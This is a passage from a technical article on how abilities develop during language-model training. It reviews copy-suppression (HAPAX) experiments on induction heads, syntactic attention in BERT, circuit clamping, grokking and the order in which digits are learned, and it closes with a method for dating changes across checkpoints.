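To find out, Şahin and colleagues trained the copy-discouraged model that earlier sections have drawn on. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text as it is but excludes a token from the loss if the token and the one before it have already occurred together in the same context. In *kestrel amber tin oak kestrel amber*, only the last *amber* is excluded. The second *kestrel* still counts, because no earlier pair predicts it. If *U* is the set of positions that still count, the loss is

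$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The model otherwise had the same architecture, data and settings as the ordinary one. A stricter version also excluded pairs that only resembled an earlier pair, such as *National* with and without a leading space, which raised the excluded share from 31.7% to 52.5%.

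| | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens | reference | 66% lower | 89% lower |
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Word translation (8 of the tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Plurals, past tenses, synonyms and antonyms (4 of the tasks) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 18.3% |

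The reductions in the first row are relative, so the HAPAX model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy. It also did far worse on most extractive tasks. For example, when asked to choose the first of three listed items, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

Only one head in the HAPAX model ever passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. In the HAPAX model, prefix matching also developed gradually over about 1,800 steps rather than suddenly, and most of the heads that matched prefixes best worked against copying.

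Training on fewer tokens does not explain the drop in copying, since the control model with randomly placed exclusions still copied well. After 5,000 steps, the control model's loss on new text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while the HAPAX model's was 3.76.

The HAPAX models nevertheless developed abstractive ability. In the two runs with the 3,000-step rise, their accuracy began to rise at the same point, although their token-loss difference had never jumped. This is strong evidence against the claim that models must go through the abrupt induction phase change before they can learn abstractive tasks.

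The experiment also shows that most of the sudden jump in the ordinary model's token-loss difference came from repeated text, which is why the measure had seemed to track in-context learning in general. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only from tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

### How far the HAPAX result goes

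Neither overall comparison of abstractive accuracy is quite fair. With ordinary prompts, a model can gain by copying labels from the examples. The task of naming a musician's instrument has only four possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the five examples. Excluding the correct answer from the examples removes this advantage but penalises copying, because every label a model could copy is then wrong. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 23.9% to zero when the correct answer was excluded, which may reflect how strongly the examples misled the model rather than how little it had learned about musicians.

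The translation and word-form tasks give a cleaner comparison because their scores hardly change when the answer is excluded. The HAPAX model did better on both, but its 6.1% score on translation is very low and does not show that a model could learn more demanding tasks without the phase change.

HAPAX reduced induction but did not remove it. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on random repetitions was 86% below the ordinary model's, and by the end it was 66% below, so copying probably recovered a little. One possible source of the remaining induction is previous-token heads, which models may also need for joining fragments of words. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores increased included two of the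 HAPAX model's final top three, and the models had the same starting weights. Some heads' starting weights may therefore happen to let them match prefixes weakly once a previous-token head provides the necessary information.

A few weak induction heads could still be enough to help a model learn abstractive tasks. The stricter version, which copied even less, offered a test of this. Its average abstractive accuracy fell by about half, but its translation score rose. The method had also removed more than half of the training signal, including some unrelated to copying, so the lower average could have come from either the reduced copying or the lost training signal.

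The main comparison used one seed per method. The two extra pairs of runs, which used different hardware and numerical precision, agreed with it. In those runs, 8 and 9 heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary models, compared with 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also gave similar results, with abstractive scores of 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for ordinary training. The random-exclusion control ran only at the smaller size and stopped at 5,000 steps, which covers the period when copying appears but not the rest of training.

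Şahin and colleagues made two earlier attempts to suppress induction, and both failed. They first penalised the attention pattern that the prefix-matching score measures. The scores fell, but the model learned to copy from the neighbouring position instead. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, but training produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. If B still appears when A is suppressed, the researcher therefore has to check that the suppression removed A's function and not just its usual attention pattern.

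Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage in the HAPAX model. Someone who studied only the finished ordinary model could easily have concluded that these heads were essential for learning the tasks.

### A prerequisite with better support

The evidence is stronger for a dependency that *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports in BERT models. These are masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. As they train, some attention heads begin to link grammatically connected words. In *the bird builds ugly nests*, one head might link *nests* to *builds* and another to *ugly*. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and measure how often the attention patterns identify the word that each word grammatically depends on.

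This measure rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether they prefer a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. The order was the same for all three seeds, but the order alone would not show that the later ability depended on the structure.

The researchers therefore added a term to the loss:

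$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{hidden words}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here *D(i)* is the set of words that depend grammatically on word *i*, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ encourages it. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for the other measures. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

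| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training also eliminated the abrupt improvement in grammar, as we would expect if the structure were a prerequisite for it. In HAPAX, by contrast, abstractive accuracy rose at the usual time.

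But suppression did not remove all grammatical ability. Guessing would give 0.50 on BLiMP, so a fall from 0.74 to 0.67 leaves about 70% of the improvement over chance. Chen and colleagues accept that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. GLUE scores and the loss also got worse, perhaps because grammatically related words are often the most useful ones for predicting a missing word. Penalising attention to other equally useful words would help show how much of the effect was specific to syntax.

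Grammar depended more on whether the model had enough of the structure than on how much it had. Encouraging the structure did not raise the BLiMP score, and grammar began to improve before the structure had finished growing. Ordinary runs with more of the structure were not better at grammar either, so a researcher looking only for a correlation would have missed the dependency. A threshold like this is also why one or two surviving induction heads in a HAPAX model matter so much for the interpretation.

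The results also depended on when the suppression ended. With the structure suppressed, the loss showed an early improvement at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. The structure formed as usual, and sometimes sooner, if they stopped suppressing it well before this point, but the usual sharp rise never came if they waited until afterwards. Lifting the suppression during the change produced the worst models. A component can therefore remain absent even after its original obstacle is gone, so it is not always safe to assume that it may still form with more training.

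### Holding part of a circuit fixed

Suppressing a component shows whether a later ability needs it. A researcher can find out which part of a circuit is delaying the rest by supplying one part from the start of training and letting the network learn the others. Singh and colleagues call this clamping, because it fixes some of the network's internal activity throughout training.

A two-layer model received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model then had to produce that character's label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them. For a long time during training, it chose one of the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

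The circuit needed three abilities. A head in the first layer had to record the previous item (marking). A head in the second layer had to find the mark that fitted the current character (matching) and send the label at that position to the output (copying).

A simple calculation shows why such a circuit can appear suddenly even if its parts improve smoothly. Singh and colleagues use a model with three learned vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the circuit's output is their product, which should be 1. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes *a* at the rate

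$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.1, *bc* is 0.01, so *a* hardly changes at first, and the same is true of *b* and *c*. The product takes about 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, but only another 1.4 units to reach 0.73. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1, *a* initially grows about 90 times faster, and the product rises from 0.1 to 0.73 in 1.2 units, with no plateau.

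Clamping produced similar patterns in the real network.

| Supplied from the start | Still to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Marking | Matching and copying | Phase change lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | Marking and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 updates |
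| Marking and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Marking and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

Supplying only the attention pattern of a previous-token head changed little, because the head also had to write the previous item into the vector. A researcher who saw the right attention pattern could therefore have wrongly assumed that this marking step was complete.

Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the complete circuit, so one could not tell from the delay alone which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

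The experiment also shows that the order in which heads form can be misleading. Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task with the others switched off, though more slowly. The head that formed second in the full network was one of the slowest when trained alone, so the other heads had changed its timing. The models were very small, the task was artificial, and the clamping experiments focused on one second-layer head, but the results at least show that how early or late a head forms does not reveal what it depends on.

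### Components that form before the behaviour changes

A model can build a component long before its answers improve. The clearest example comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. As Barez and colleagues recount, small networks trained on some of the possible sums soon get those right but stay near chance on the rest. Much later, their accuracy on the rest suddenly rises. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

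Measurements inside such networks showed that a circuit for the general rule grew gradually during the plateau, while the network was still answering from memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped when the circuit was complete, and training then removed the parts that stored the memorised sums. A researcher who tested a checkpoint from the middle of the plateau would have seen it fail completely on new sums and might have concluded that nothing relevant had formed.

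Language models show a smaller gap of this kind when they learn to copy. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, head scores always improved before accuracy on repeated sequences. Even a short lag can reverse the apparent order of two abilities. In a hypothetical training run, head scores rise at 3,000 updates, another ability appears at 3,200, and accuracy rises at 3,400. Induction would seem to come before the other ability if the researcher dated it by head scores, but after it if they used accuracy.

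The choice of measure can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a task requires five correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, raising the model's accuracy on each token from 50% to 90% raises its score on the whole task from about 3% to 59%. Graded measures, which give partial credit, help rule this out. Chen and colleagues used such measures and still found abrupt changes.

Researchers usually design internal measures after working out the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for using these measures as early warnings is retrospective. A measure built around one mechanism may also stay flat in a new model that is learning the same behaviour in another way.

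### Components that fade or take on another role

The last checkpoint may no longer contain what made an ability possible. Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads begin as induction heads and later become function-vector heads. This may be a common route, but strong induction heads do not seem to be necessary for function-vector heads to develop. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and remained important for abstractive tasks, even though very few of its heads had ever matched prefixes strongly.

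Barez and colleagues also report that an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change. For example, head 5 might do most of a model's copying between updates 2,000 and 6,000, after which head 9 takes over. A researcher who identified head 9 in the final model and checked only that head in earlier checkpoints would date the start of copying thousands of updates too late. It is safer to score every head at every checkpoint, then look at the best score and the number of heads that pass the threshold.

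Another mistake is to treat a component that has faded, like many of the ordinary model's induction heads, as one that never existed. If B is still present after A has gone, B does not need A to keep working, but it may have needed A to develop.

### Skills that develop in an unexpected order

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shattered Compositionality* that a model learning addition gets the thousands digit right before the units. People adding on paper start with the units, because each column may pass a carry to the next. Researchers often guess prerequisites from the way people solve a task, which in this case would lead them to assume wrongly that a model that gets the thousands digit right can already get the units right.

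In one study, transformers with about 10.6 million parameters, trained to add four numbers between 0 and 999, learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. Writing the answer backwards, with the units first, slowed learning but did not change this order.

Zhao and colleagues explain this using the mutual information between digits of the input and digits of the answer, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large total more likely, so by itself it helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. A units digit by itself doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer, because the other numbers can shift the result to any of the ten digits with equal probability.

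This changes once the model has information about the carry. For a simpler case, suppose we add two digits and one of them is 7. The other could be anything from 0 to 9, so the last digit of the sum could be anything too. But if we know the column produces a carry, the other digit must be between 3 and 9, and the last digit of the sum must be between 0 and 6. In the four-number problem, the thousands digit of the answer is the carry from the hundreds column. Learning it therefore helps the model predict the hundreds digit, and the same reasoning applies to each digit down to the units.

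To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of steps, the lower digits mostly stayed near the 90% error rate of guessing. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, the researchers also tried keeping the correct answers and excluding the thousands digit from the loss. The three lower digits again stayed near 90% error. In this set-up, learning the lower digits seems to depend on first learning the highest one, although in addition the higher digits depend on carries from the lower ones.

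The dependency may hold only for this training method and data. Similar models trained to multiply by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends at once. The larger multiplication models of Bai and colleagues also learned the outer digits before the middle ones.

Learning one skill can also make a model temporarily worse at another. Zhao and colleagues trained models to identify which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal. The models first learned to compare the thousands digits. At around 200 steps, they began to learn when to answer "equal", and made more mistakes on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit. Later they could do both. Someone who tested only the checkpoint at 200 steps could have reported that the model lacked an ability it had shown shortly before and would soon show again.

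### Reading a series of checkpoints

The researcher should choose a graded measure for the component and another for the behaviour before looking at the results, and use the same test inputs throughout. An untrained copy of the model gives a chance baseline for each measure. The earliest checkpoint must come before the component is likely to form. For induction heads, the formula based on batch size and context size gives a rough estimate of when this happens.

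The next step is to date each change. Chen and colleagues look for the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. If *f(t)* is the measurement at step *t* and Δ is the spacing between checkpoints, the break is the *t* that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

Here is how this works on an invented series, with checkpoints every 1,000 updates.

| Updates | Best prefix-matching score | Accuracy on repeated tokens | Accuracy on translation |
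|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 6% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 80% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 90% | 2% |
| 6,000 | 0.60 | 91% | 12% |
| 7,000 | 0.45 | 90% | 19% |

For the prefix-matching score at 2,000 updates, the formula gives (0.55 − 0.04) − (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.49, the highest value in that column. The breaks for repetition and translation are at 3,000 and 5,000 updates. The formula picks a point even when the curve is only noise, so the researcher should check that other seeds give similar dates. The dates are also no more precise than the spacing between checkpoints, so if two changes happen between the same pair of checkpoints, the researcher cannot tell from the series which came first.

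The whole table supports a different conclusion from its last row alone. By 7,000 updates the best head scores only 0.45, but copying is still at 90%, so several weaker heads or another mechanism must be producing much of the copying. It would be wrong to say that induction heads never formed in this model.

The table also shows translation improving after induction, but this doesn't by itself show that translation needs induction. To test that, the researcher can train three continuations from the checkpoint at 2,000 updates. The first trains as usual, the second excludes copyable tokens from the loss, and the third excludes the same number of tokens at random. If copying falls in the second continuation but not in the third, the researcher can use what happens to translation to judge whether it needs induction.

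| Translation when copying is suppressed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Improves at the usual time | Strong induction is not a prerequisite, though a weak remnant might be |
| Improves later | Induction helps, or the model is using a slower route |
| Does not improve, although it does in the random control | Induction is probably a prerequisite under these training conditions |
| Improves earlier or further | The two abilities compete |

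If translation does not improve, the researcher should keep training long enough to tell a delay from a permanent failure. Starting the suppression at another checkpoint would show whether the result depends on a critical period, as it did for syntactic attention structure.

A researcher needs a test like this before using one ability to draw conclusions about another in a new model. If suppressing induction always prevented translation in similar models, a new model that translates well almost certainly formed induction heads at some point. The researcher would have to examine its current weights to find out whether it still has them.
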